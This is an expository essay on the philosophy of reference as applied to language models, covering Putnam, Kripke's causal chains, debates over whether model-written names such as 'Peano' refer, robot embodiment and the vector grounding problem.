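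In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), a paper about language models, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well, but then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus couldn't help, because it wouldn't know what A's words referred to. When they tried a similar request on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, its advice was useless.

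Contrary to this forecast, later language models give sensible answers to such requests. But Bender and Koller also had an argument that doesn't depend on the octopus failing. They defined meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. They argued that a learner who has only the words has only one side of this relation. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that much of a word's meaning lies in how the concept behind it relates to other concepts, and that a model can learn those relations from text.

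Putnam could accept that reply, because the word "apple" could have a rich role in the machine's conversation and still not refer to apples. His example has also held up better than the octopus, because he stipulated from the start that the machine's answers were perfect. Better answers therefore can't refute him, and a system can escape his argument only by doing something besides answering.

### Machines with cameras and hands

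Many AI systems now have both entry and exit rules. Google's *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence* shows a model receiving video frames and marking where a green bowl, a wallet and a phone are in each. The model goes from the sight of a bowl to the words "green bowl", as an entry rule requires. For an exit rule, which leads from words to action, Google DeepMind (2025) describes a robot asked to sort laundry by colour. Its model reasons in English that white clothes go in the white bin and other colours in the black one, and that it should pick up the red sweater. The robot then moves the sweater.

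*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a later model in this series as a step forward in understanding video and organising a robot's tasks. The model can also call Google Search, so it could find out about a blight without waiting for someone to mention it. It would still rely on what other people had written, like the hermit reading his post.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a "vision-language-action model" that turns camera images and instructions in words into movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable model of this kind. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot "Brain," Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), humanoid robots used it on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany to pick up loose metal brackets, sort them and place them in the right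 containers. They succeeded 96% of the time, though the project is still a proof of concept. One model managed the workflow and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands, so the exit rule belongs to the two models together. That seems no stranger than a person using different parts of the brain to talk and to grasp.

General-purpose language models can control robots too. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model practised ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, with five attempts at each. It then got ten attempts at each task in new surroundings, with only the notes and code it had saved. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, but in 90 attempts the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks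 language models first and second in its index of robot control, ahead of any system designed for robots, though most tasks with real robots remain unsolved.

These failures are weak evidence about reference, since a clumsy person who drops every plate still refers to plates. The simulation is a bigger problem. The camera never had a dish in front of it, only images generated by a program, so the models are in much the same position as a brain in a vat. The test shows that they can turn images into decisions and decisions into movements, but it doesn't connect them to dishes.

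Tests with physical robots do provide contact with real things. Toropov (2026) reports in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, used camera images to guide a two-armed robot and chose the right object in 90% of attempts. When it instead had to choose ready-made movements from text descriptions, it scored only 25% on an easier test.

The same model has also produced something close to the reverse of the ant's line. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave the model a cheap robot arm, some brushes and a reference image, and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. The fifth version was very good. If the reference image had shown another bridge, the arm would have painted something else. The employee also asked for that particular bridge, so the painting is a picture of it by the standard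 of the maker's intention, whether or not the model had any intentions of its own.

The table sets Putnam's complaints against three ways of using a current model.

| What Putnam's machine can't do | Typed conversation only | With pictures and web search | In a robot with cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise an apple | No, because it receives no pictures | Yes, in a picture | Yes, if one is in view |
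| Go from experience to words | Only from typed words | Yes | Yes |
| Go from words to other actions | No | Partly, for example by ordering apples online | Yes, within the limits of its skill |
| Find out that apples have gone | Only if someone says so | Yes, if it searches | Yes for those in view; for the rest it needs search or a report |

Whether a model meets Putnam's conditions therefore depends partly on what people connect it to. In earlier robot tests, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly but could complete real tasks by supervising a trained controller. *Robot-Use Agents* suggests that AI agents may soon be able to use any physical robot as a tool. The same model could then have a robot body in one conversation and be limited to text in another.

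The first column of the table also makes some models look more like Putnam's machine than they are. His machine had no way to use a camera. A model that has learned to interpret pictures keeps that ability when someone sends it only text, just as a person sitting in the dark keeps the ability to recognise apples by sight.

### Does the robot refer?

Putnam says that without entry and exit rules, there is no reason to regard a machine's conversation as more than syntactic play. He doesn't say that having such rules is enough for reference. If it were, the robots in the Mercedes factories would refer to brackets. The brains in a vat have senses and try to act, but he denies that they refer to trees, because neither their senses nor their attempts to act connect them to any trees.

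The factory robot's camera views real brackets. The robot responds to them and moves them, and its camera input would be different if the tray were empty rather than full. None of Putnam's objections to the conversation machine applies to this robot's use of the word "bracket". A robot that sorts brackets on request and can answer questions about them also has much of the ability that Putnam identified with having a concept.

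On Putnam's own account, this removes his reason for denying that the robot refers. It doesn't prove that the robot does refer, because he never said which connections and abilities would be enough. But anyone who still denies it needs an argument that doesn't rest on the ant. Searle had one, since he thought cameras and arms add nothing to understanding. Someone who agrees with Millikan could ask whether training gives the robot's internal states a function, as natural selection did for the bee's dance.

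The answer may also vary from word to word. A factory robot handles brackets but has no contact with the steeples of New England, and no robot built in 2026 can see Churchill, who died in 1965. For words like "steeple" and "Churchill", even a robot with excellent eyesight has to rely on what other people have written, said and photographed, as people born after 1965 do for Churchill.

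## A language model's sentence about Peano

Most people who talk about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano (1858–1932) never met him. They can refer to him because his name was passed down to them from people who had met him. Language models also get his name from other people, through their writing. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough for the name to refer to Peano when a model produces it, and much of their debate starts from a new version of Putnam's ant.

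Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a picnic at which ants happen to form the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand. At the same time, you get a text message with the same words from Luke, who is taking a logic class. Luke is wrong, because Kurt Gödel was the one who proved, roughly, that no consistent set of axioms for arithmetic can prove every truth about whole numbers. But Luke has still said something about Peano, while the ants haven't said anything about anyone. If a language model produces the same words, its output could be a false sentence, like Luke's, or a pattern that only looks like a sentence, like the ants'.

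Whether a model's words refer to anything matters to anyone who checks its work. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, point out that if a model writes a biography of Peano in which "Peano" refers to nobody, we can't call its sentences about Peano true or false.

### Words that refer and speakers who refer

Whether a model's words refer is a different question from whether the model refers. Saul Kripke distinguished what a speaker refers to from what the speaker's words refer to. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green gives the example of a neighbour who admires a wolfhound and says, "That deerhound is beautiful." She is referring to the wolfhound, but her word "deerhound" refers to dogs of another breed.

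Words can also refer when the thing that produces them doesn't, as when a record player plays Churchill's speech. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only about the words, as do most philosophers who think model-written text refers. The claim that a model's words refer is easier to defend than the claim that the model itself does, because it doesn't require the model to have a mind.

### Chains of use

According to an older theory, associated with Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, a name refers to whoever fits the description the speaker connects with it. Luke's case is a problem for this theory. Suppose he knew of Peano only from an article consisting of one false sentence, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Only Gödel fits what Luke believes about "Peano", so if the theory were right, Luke's message would be about Gödel and would be true.

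In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Kripke offered a different picture. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, other people meet him, and the name spreads from one speaker to the next. Someone who has picked up the name "Richard Feynman" in the market place can refer to Feynman without being able to tell him from Murray Gell-Mann, another physicist, because a **causal-historical chain** of uses leads from the speaker back to Feynman. Luke's message is about Peano for the same reason. The article's author got the name from someone, who got it from someone else, and the chain leads back to a child in Piedmont in 1858.

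Mandelkern and Linzen use this view against a common argument that a language model's words can't refer. The argument is that a model trained on text has received only strings of symbols, and the shape of a string doesn't determine what it stands for.

1. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano, although Luke has never had anything to do with him, couldn't tell him from Gödel, and has only a false belief about him.
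2. Referring to someone by name therefore doesn't require experience of that person, true beliefs about them or an ability to recognise them. The history of the name can be enough.
3. The strings in a model's training text have histories of this kind, because people wrote them to talk about things.
4. So the fact that a model lacks experience of Peano doesn't show that its word "Peano" fails to refer to him.

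It doesn't matter that the model has no access to the history of the name, because Luke has none either. If he had to guess, he would say the chain led back to the man who discovered incompleteness.

This argument removes an objection but doesn't prove that the model's words refer. For "Peano" to refer, the model's use of it would have to continue the chain in the right way, and Mandelkern and Linzen say that whether it does is a tricky question they can't settle. They think the answer depends on whether a model counts as part of our speech community. The case for including it is that it converses in fairly ordinary ways and can draw the inferences we expect of someone who uses a word, such as the inference from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree".

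Mandelkern and Linzen also consider whether a speaker needs a certain intention for a word to refer. Luke's case rules out the requirement that a speaker intend to refer to whoever fits his beliefs. A weaker requirement is that he intend the word to refer to whatever its history in his community determines. Few people think about speech communities, and small children can't, so this intention would have to be implicit. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have it, but warn against demanding more of a model than of a child.

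### Izzy and the text screen

Mandelkern and Linzen's last example tests whether isolation from the world prevents reference. In it, Izzy has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He learns to use it and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to say that Izzy has joined our speech community and has referred to Peano.

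The table compares the four cases.

| | The ants | Luke | Izzy | A text-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the name come from people who used it for Peano? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any contact with the world except through text? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Able to recognise Peano? | No | No | No | No |
| Intends to use the name as others do? | No | Yes, implicitly | Presumably | Disputed |

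Like Putnam's conversation machine, Izzy couldn't recognise an apple, and he can do nothing about apples except send messages. If Izzy refers to apples, Putnam was wrong to treat the machine's similar limitations as proof that it doesn't.

Izzy's example is less help with the last row of the table. Izzy has a human brain, and anyone who sincerely types "Get me out of here!" has desires and intentions. People who judge that he refers to Peano may be relying on this. The example gives good reason to think that isolation doesn't prevent reference, but it can't show that a model without intentions would also refer to Peano.

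### Oxygen and the aardvark

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag argues that the history of a word doesn't determine what it refers to, even when people use it. He starts from a theory of explanation on which "Why did this happen?" is always short for "Why did this happen rather than that?", so a good answer has to cite something that makes the difference. Paresis, for example, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in about one in ten of them. If John has paresis and José doesn't, we can explain the difference by saying that only John had untreated syphilis.

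The history of the word "water" explains why it refers to H₂O rather than to XYZ, the liquid on Twin Earth, because XYZ played no part in that history. But that history doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than to oxygen. Whenever people pointed to water and named it, oxygen was there too, so every causal chain that leads back to H₂O also leads back to oxygen.

Ostertag considers whether ordinary speakers' deference to chemists could settle what "water" refers to, since chemists doing scientific work use the word only for pure samples of H₂O and never for pure oxygen. But chemists use the word differently for different purposes. A chemist who asks for warm water to heat a flask will accept ordinary water, while one who is studying isotopes may not. Speakers would have to defer to exactly the right uses, which seems to require the kind of beliefs and abilities that the appeal to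 history was supposed to make unnecessary.

The oxygen problem is real, and it also affects names, since the chain that leads back to the infant Peano also leads back to his head. But the problem concerns how a word first gets its reference, and English speakers had somehow settled what "water" refers to long before anyone built a language model. Luke does nothing to exclude oxygen when he says "water", or to exclude Peano's head when he says "Peano". If he can take over a reference that other people have settled, the oxygen problem gives no reason to think that a model can't.

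Ostertag's other argument is about how speakers take over a name's reference from others. Kripke wrote that to do this, people who pick up a name must intend to use it for whatever it referred to when they heard it. If Kripke hears "Napoleon" and decides that it would be a nice name for his pet aardvark, he doesn't meet this condition. A causal chain still leads from the aardvark's name back to the emperor, but the name now refers to the aardvark.

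Philosophers call the intention that Kripke requires a **deferential intention**. Ostertag accepts that model-written text could in principle refer if models could have such intentions, or if reference didn't depend on deferring to earlier speakers, but he has doubts about both.

### Design in place of intention

The aardvark's owner lacks the usual intention and also has a contrary one, to use the name for something new. The example therefore doesn't settle whether a name keeps its reference only if the speaker intends it to, or whether it is enough that nobody intends to change it.

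In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch uses this gap to defend the view that language models can refer. He makes his task harder by assuming that models have no mental states at all. He distinguishes learning a name from using it later. People who already know a name usually produce it automatically, without intending each time to use it as others do. So Koch thinks that a name someone has learned keeps its reference unless they decide to use it differently.

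When a speaker first learns a name, however, something has to connect their future use of it with other people's past use. A deferential intention makes this connection in people, but Koch argues that a language model's design makes it instead. Engineers train the model to predict how human text continues, so it keeps using words as the people who wrote its training text used them. Kripke wanted to exclude speakers who break with the existing use of a name, and a system designed so that it can't do this meets his purpose without an intention.

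Koch's claim that such breaks can't happen is too strong. A model asked to name an aardvark may well suggest "Napoleon". Koch could reply that people name pets after emperors too, so the model is still continuing a human practice. But its training text contains several practices that involve the same name, and the model's design alone doesn't determine which one a particular output continues.

Green disputes Koch's claim that models are built to apply words "in just the same way" as their training text. Models represent words as positions in a space, based on statistics about where the words occur, and there is no agreed evidence that people learn words like this. A person might have written "red" while looking at a beach ball, which a text-only model can't do. Green also thinks having no contrary intention is too weak a condition. If a woman mentioned Obama several times and then told us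 she hadn't intended to refer to anyone, we would begin to doubt that she had been talking about him.

Green reaches a similar conclusion about models from J. L. Austin's idea of a **phatic act**, which is uttering words as words of a language with a certain grammar, whether or not the speaker understands them. Green could say "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that it is a Swahili sentence with a noun and a verb. He would still have uttered words that mean "the dog barks", and someone who knows Swahili could judge whether they were true. If dust on a worktop happened to spell the same sentence, there would be no words there, because the grammar of Swahili had no influence on how the dust settled. Grammar strongly influences what a language model produces, so Green concludes that models perform phatic acts, and that their words have their usual meanings and refer as usual.

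In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replies that his claim was about what engineers build models to do, and that a model can continue our use of a name by means quite different from ours. It also doesn't matter that a model can't see a beach ball, because on Kripke's picture people can refer to things they couldn't recognise. Koch adds that Austin's phatic acts themselves require intentions, since someone whose cough sounds exactly like "go" hasn't uttered the word, however good their grammar is.

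His best objection uses a made-up name. Suppose that Koch, who knows English grammar, utters the random name "Buguhajorishka", and that somebody happens to be called that. He hasn't referred to this person, because knowing grammar can't connect a name with its bearer.

Green could answer that a phatic act can use a name only if it belongs to the speaker's language, and that the model's "Peano" belongs to English because it comes from English text. This seems reasonable, but it relies on the causal history that Green hoped to do without.

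### What the designers intended

In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler agrees with Koch that a model's names can refer, but denies that training connects the model to Kripke's chains. Wheeler thinks training uses people's posts only as data about which words follow which. Similarly, someone could use the works of Kant and A. J. Ayer to find out how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, and what the two were writing about wouldn't affect the count.

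Wheeler relies instead on what the designers intended. Suppose a father and son who are both called Samuel share an email account, and their bank automatically sends a message addressed to "Samuel". The message is definitely addressed to one of them, although nobody at the bank has either man in mind, because the general intentions of the programmers and staff are enough. Similarly, a thermostat that displays the temperature displays a truth, because people designed it to do so. Designers built ChatGPT to give true and relevant answers, so when it works as they intended, its sentences are true. Wheeler borrows Millikan's notion of a proper function, with designers in place of natural selection. An exact duplicate of the model that came into existence by accident, as Swampman did, would state no truths.

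The comparison with word counts understates what a model retains from training. A count of "and" discards everything that distinguishes Kant from Ayer, but a trained model can summarize what each of them thought. Part of Wheeler's evidence is ChatGPT's account of how it works, which is weak evidence, and some of it counts against Wheeler's view. One reply that Wheeler prints describes the vector for "Botticelli" as inheriting its shape from the community's uses of the name.

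The Peano sentence also raises a difficulty for Wheeler's suggestion that ChatGPT treats names more or less as detailed descriptions. A real model has been trained on a good deal of text about Peano's axioms, so most of its descriptions of "Peano" fit Peano. But if a model's only information about him were the false sentence that Luke read, its description would fit Gödel. Wheeler seems to need the chain after all to explain why that model's sentence would be false, as Luke's is.

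### A bat in the window

So far, the dispute has been about a general intention to use words as other people do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that speakers need more specific intentions as well. Their argument has two premises:

1. A language model's output has a literal meaning only if the model has certain kinds of intentions.
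2. Language models can't plausibly have intentions of those kinds.

If both are true, the model's sentence about Peano means nothing, and its word "Peano" refers to nobody.

The main example for the first premise is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". Sita says this after mistaking an object in the window for the flying mammal. Everyone else can see that the object is a cricket bat and naturally takes her to be talking about one. Most people would still judge that what she said was false. Her intention, not the most reasonable interpretation, determines which kind of bat she was talking about.

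Many other words raise the same issue. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either. "Malik is quite tall" is true if Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, and the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue more generally that any string of letters could have infinitely many meanings in different possible languages, so a speaker always needs an intention that selects one set of conventions.

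They don't mean that speakers consciously choose a meaning for every word. Sita has two concepts, one for each kind of bat. If her thought about the mammal leads her to speak, that is enough to count as an implicit intention to talk about the mammal. A speaker can also sometimes rely on someone else's intention. If Sita overhears the sentence without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, she can still report, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window."

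The examples do show that Sita's intention selects one of the meanings "bat" already has in English. But if nothing selects one, the natural conclusion is that the sentence is ambiguous, not that it is meaningless in the way the ants' pattern is. Green takes this line about "Aristotle", which names both an ancient philosopher and a Greek shipping magnate. Often the surrounding text shows which one a model's sentence is about, and where it doesn't, the name is ambiguous, as people's words sometimes are. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore rely heavily on their general argument about possible languages. A defender of reference can answer that the model's training text came from actual languages, so the model's history has already excluded nearly all other possible languages.

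### Does a model have one vector for "bat"?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye base their second premise on how language models work. Software first splits text into tokens, common strings of characters that are often not whole words, and gives each one a number. The model processes vectors, or lists of numbers, that stand for these tokens. The same kind of system can learn from protein data or brain scans, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye see nothing in it that marks its input as language. They also say that the letters b, a, t will have the same vector whether the text is about mammals or cricket. If so, the model has nothing like Sita's two concepts, and none of its states could amount to an intention to talk about one kind of bat.

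A transformer, the type of model behind current chatbots, starts with the same vector for every occurrence of a token, but each layer then adjusts that vector using information from the surrounding tokens. By the later layers, the vector for "bat" in a passage about caves is different from the one in a passage about cricket.

Coenen and colleagues (2019) studied BERT, an early transformer, and found that its vectors for an ambiguous word form separate clusters, one for each sense. Mandelkern and Linzen cite this result in discussing the sentence "Kim won't eat the kiwi", where "kiwi" could be a fruit or a bird. They think we can often tell from the vector alone which sense the word has, without attributing an intention to the model.

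BERT uses the text on both sides of a word, whereas chatbots usually produce text from left to right, so only earlier words can affect the vector for "bat" when it appears. In a conversation, though, the earlier words include the user's question. In one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, a chatbot answers the question "Are there any mammals that can fly?" by mentioning a bat. They say there is no fact about which kind of bat the answer concerns. But the question contains the word "mammals", and its effect on the vector for "bat" is the fact they say is missing.

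The behaviour of more recent models also suggests that they distinguish different senses. In an exchange that Wheeler prints, GPT-5 treats "Did Tom Jones perform in Las Vegas?" as a question about the Welsh singer and "What themes are central to *Tom Jones*?" as one about the novel. This evidence is less direct than the clusters in BERT, because it shows that the rest of the question affects how the model treats the name, but not where in the model the difference lies.

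The single-vector claim therefore misdescribes what a transformer does with a word in context, and the second premise loses its clearest support. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still say that two clusters of vectors have no more meaning in themselves than two piles of sand, and ask what makes one of them about mammals. That question is about what a model's internal states represent, and they can't answer it by pointing to a token's initial vector.

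### The dominant source of a name

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed a different kind of answer in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Cappelen and Dever think philosophers have built too much human psychology into theories of reference. On their view, once that psychology is removed, an AI system can refer to an object if that object is the dominant causal source of a set of information the system received in training. The information doesn't have to be true, and the system doesn't have to intend anything. If most of what a model has stored under "Peano" ultimately comes from Peano, its word "Peano" refers to him.

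Hattiangadi and Schoubye base an objection on the name Muhammad, which millions of people share. Either no single person is the dominant source of what a model associates with the name, or the source is someone famous, such as the boxer Muhammad Ali. In the second case, the name would refer to the boxer even when the model's output gave some other Muhammad his credit score.

This objection is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the model has a single vector for the name. If a model keeps information about different Muhammads apart, each body of information can have its own dominant source. Peano's case may be harder, because if the author of Luke's article wrongly attached Peano's name to the story of Gödel's proof, Gödel is arguably the dominant source of the information. A model trained on many such articles might then use "Peano" to refer to Gödel, and its sentence about incompleteness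 would be true.

### Photocopies

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use copying to show how a model without beliefs or intentions could still produce meaningful text. In their terms, words have *basic* meaning when someone with beliefs and intentions produces them, and *derivative* meaning when they get their meaning from words with basic meaning. If the wind blows a page about Shakespeare into a faulty photocopier, the name on the copies still refers to Shakespeare, although nobody meant to copy it.

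A language model usually writes new sentences, so Lederman and Mahowald first consider simpler systems. One of these picks words at random from human text. If it happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the name refers to Shakespeare because the system copied it from a text about him. The sentence as a whole doesn't mean anything, because the words came together by accident. Another system takes a human sentence and replaces the name in it with another name. If it produces "Plato was born in 1564", the sentence is false but meaningful, even if nobody has written it before, because the system reliably preserves the grammar of the original.

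Grammar alone isn't enough, since many grammatical sentences make no sense. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a language model preserves **intelligibility**. It produces text that English speakers can understand because it was trained on text they could understand. On this account, the name in the sentence about Peano refers to him because it comes from human uses of the name, and the whole sentence has a meaning because the model is sensitive to whether a sentence makes sense.

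Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copy has a meaning only if the copying preserves the original meaning. A photograph of the ants' trail means no more than the trail does. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same sentences as English but very different meanings. A model trained on that community's texts would be identical to one trained on ours and produce the same output. They conclude that models respond to statistical patterns and not to intelligibility.

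But texts in English* are intelligible to people who speak it. The example changes what the sentences mean but not whether they make sense, so we shouldn't expect the output to change. To test Lederman and Mahowald's claim, we would have to train a model on text that made no sense in any language, and that model presumably wouldn't produce good English. A supporter of Kripke can accept the rest of the example. Two models could produce the same sentence, one about Peano and the other about something else, because the words in their training texts had different histories, much as Putnam and his double use the same word for different trees.

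Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why models' answers seem meaningful and are so useful. They say that readers give the answers an **ersatz meaning**. If Sita found the ants' trail, she would automatically read it as an English sentence, as if a competent speaker had written it. We do the same with a model's output and often learn something true. But readers would learn about Peano from the ants' trail only by luck, whereas they regularly learn about him from a model's answers. This regularity comes from the training text, and a defender of derivative meaning will say that it makes a model's answer a copy rather than an accident like the trail.

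### Names that a model invents

Derivative meaning can't explain every case. Lederman and Mahowald point out that models also invent names for things they have just created. Suppose a model writes a program, calls one part of it "Marigold", and later reports that Marigold contains an error. The report seems to be about that part of the program, and it may be true. Nobody in the training data used "Marigold" for that part, so the name can't have inherited its reference from their usage.

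The case is easy to explain if the model has beliefs and intentions, since it could then name things as people do. Lederman and Mahowald argue that it may have them if **interpretationism** is true. On this view, which they associate with Dennett and Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. The system doesn't have to be conscious or intelligent, and its beliefs don't have to correspond to particular parts of it.

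If interpretationism is correct, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise is doubtful, because they infer from a model's internal workings that it has no intentions. Models could also have the deferential intention that Ostertag doubts they can have. But many philosophers reject interpretationism, and they could say instead that a user who goes on talking about "Marigold" gives the name its reference. That explanation is weaker if nobody reads the report, or if its only reader is another model.

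### Meaning from the language

Pepp, in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, traces the sceptics' conclusion to a one-sided view of meaning. On a "subjectivist" view, words get their meaning from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces them. On a "consumerist" view, they get it from the language, which speakers use as they find it. Pepp thinks that human speech has meaning in both ways, and that a model's output has meaning only in the second way but that this meaning isn't an illusion.

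Pepp's view still requires an account of when something counts as using a language. The ants' pattern has the shape of an English sentence, but nobody thinks the ants are using English. The natural answer is that a model produces its sentence because of how English speakers use those words, whereas the ants would have crawled the same way if English had never existed. Pepp's view then seems to depend on the same kind of history as the other views.

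Baggio and Murphy, who are internalists about language, reject the idea that any word has a meaning apart from speakers and listeners. They think words work by prompting operations in people's minds. In their view, people rather than words refer, so even the words of Luke's message refer to nothing by themselves. The message on your phone and the pattern in the sand give your mind exactly the same kind of data, but you suspect an intention behind only the message.

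They also argue that Kripke's picture fits only some words, such as names like "Peano" and perhaps words like "water". It is hard to say what object a chain for "democracy" or "love" would start from. The word "here" refers to where the speaker is, and a language model isn't obviously anywhere. "Us" depends on which people the speaker has in mind. This is a fair limit on the argument from history, because even if the model's word "Peano" refers to Peano, it doesn't follow that all its words work in the same way.

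Another of their objections is weaker. They imagine a model trained only on ant trails that happen to spell out English sentences. They think its output would obviously have no philosophical importance, even if it were as fluent and accurate as that of a model trained on Wikipedia. But Mandelkern and Linzen would expect this model's words not to refer, because nobody had ever used its training text to talk about anything, so the example supports their claim that history matters.

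Baggio and Murphy still want to say that a model's article about electrons contains mistakes. They suggest that the text can be *about* electrons, meaning that it has the subject matter it would have if a person had written it, although neither the model nor its words refer to electrons. This gives them most of what their opponents want, since a sentence that is about Peano in this sense, and is false because he didn't prove the theorem, is already much more like Luke's message than like the ants' trail.

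### What each side has to show

Those who think a model's word "Peano" refers to Peano have to show that training continues the practice of using his name. Showing that the practice affects the model isn't enough, because the practice also affects a count of how often "Peano" appears in print, and nobody would say the number refers to Peano. They can appeal to Koch's design, Wheeler's designers or Lederman and Mahowald's intelligibility. Whichever they choose has to connect the name with Peano even when the sentence is false, without also implying that the ants' marks refer to him. They need a separate explanation for names a model invents.

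Sceptics have to show that reference requires an intention, not just the absence of a contrary one. The intention must be simple enough for a small child to have, but one that a model lacks, and they can't prove the lack by claiming that "bat" has the same vector in every context. They also have to explain why a model's sentence has no meaning if the accidental photocopy and the bank's automatic message do, or else accept that a great deal of ordinary print is meaningless too.

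At present, the sceptics seem to have the harder case to make about familiar names. The model's sentence has a connection with Peano that the ants' pattern lacks. Objections that this is the wrong kind of connection either also apply to Luke or rely on a mistaken account of how models process words. But this conclusion is only about the words. Whether the model itself refers to Peano, as Luke does, depends on whether any of its internal states are about him.

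## The internal states of a language model

When Luke thinks about Peano, he is in a state that is about Peano. The closest thing to such a state in a language model is one of the vectors that its layers produce for each token. The model uses the final layer's vector to calculate how likely each possible next token is. In Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, each vector is a list of 4,096 numbers.

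We can treat such a list as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, just as two numbers give a point on a sheet of paper. The points often form recognisable patterns. For example, a simple formula turns the points for places into a rough map of the world. But the ant's track wouldn't have represented France even if it had happened to follow the country's coastline, so a map inside a model may not represent anything either.

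### Finding a map in a model

Researchers usually look for such patterns with a **linear probe**, a formula that predicts some fact from a model's vectors. To predict a city's latitude from the numbers x₁ to x₄₀₉₆ in its vector, the probe calculates

latitude ≈ w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆x₄₀₉₆ + b

The researcher takes some cities whose latitudes are known and, without changing the model, adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the predictions are as accurate as possible.

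A probe with 4,097 adjustable numbers can match the latitudes of 4,000 cities almost perfectly, even if those latitudes are assigned at random. Researchers therefore test the probe on cities they left out when fitting it. If it still does well, the vectors vary with latitude in some regular way, which rules out a coincidence like the resemblance between the ant's line and Churchill.

Success on new cities shows that the vectors carry information about places. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Dretske and others hold that a system can represent the world only if it carries information about the world. But smoke carries information about fire, and few people would say that smoke represents fire.

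### The vector grounding problem

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) adapt Harnad's question about symbols and ask how a list of numbers could be about anything outside the model unless people interpret it that way. They mention words that ants form in the sand by chance, which they consider mere shapes until someone reads them.

Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "grounding" for five different relations. For a model's internal representation of the word "dog", these would be:

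- **referential** grounding, which connects it with dogs;
- **sensorimotor** grounding, which connects it with sensory representations, such as an image of a dog;
- **relational** grounding, which connects it with the representations of other words, such as "pet" and "furry";
- **communicative** grounding, in which two speakers make sure they are using the same concept of a dog;
- **epistemic** grounding, which connects it with stored information about dogs.

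Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. The other kinds of grounding connect one representation with another, which leaves open what makes the second one about dogs, say. Putnam's appeal to the ant's intention has the same difficulty. Coelho Mollo and Millière make an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in their role in reasoning.

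The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for referential grounding, taken from function-based theories like Millikan's. An internal state must carry information about a thing through suitable causal links, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Training can count as selection, as evolution does.

A model trained only on text gets its information indirectly, from people who have dealt with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think this matters much, since most people's thoughts about enriched uranium, like Luke's about Peano, also depend on what others have told them.

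### How training could supply a function

The function is harder to establish, because a model's basic training rewards it only for predicting the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument therefore concerns the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the one with fewer falsehoods. Training then makes the preferred answers more likely. It preserves states that carry information about Peano because they help produce true answers about him. Those states then have the function of tracking facts about Peano, even if they sometimes fail.

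They quote Jumbly Grindrod's objection that it would be odd if such a "relatively marginal procedure" determined whether a model has intentionality. They reply that whether a model's states are about anything is a separate question from how impressive its abilities are. Many simple organisms have states that represent something without doing anything impressive.

A more serious problem is that the judges can only prefer answers they believe are true. If they all thought Peano had proved that arithmetic is incomplete, training would favour states that led to this answer. We could then say that the states' function is to track the judges' beliefs and not the facts, much as we can say that a frog's state represents either food or small, dark, moving things. This is less of a problem when a computer checks the answers, for instance by running a program the model has written.

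Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that learning to predict text can be enough by itself for a model's internal states to represent the world. There are far more descriptions than situations, so a model can predict descriptions more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising the descriptions. Training should therefore favour internal states that track the situation. They expect this to happen only in limited domains, such as games with strict rules.

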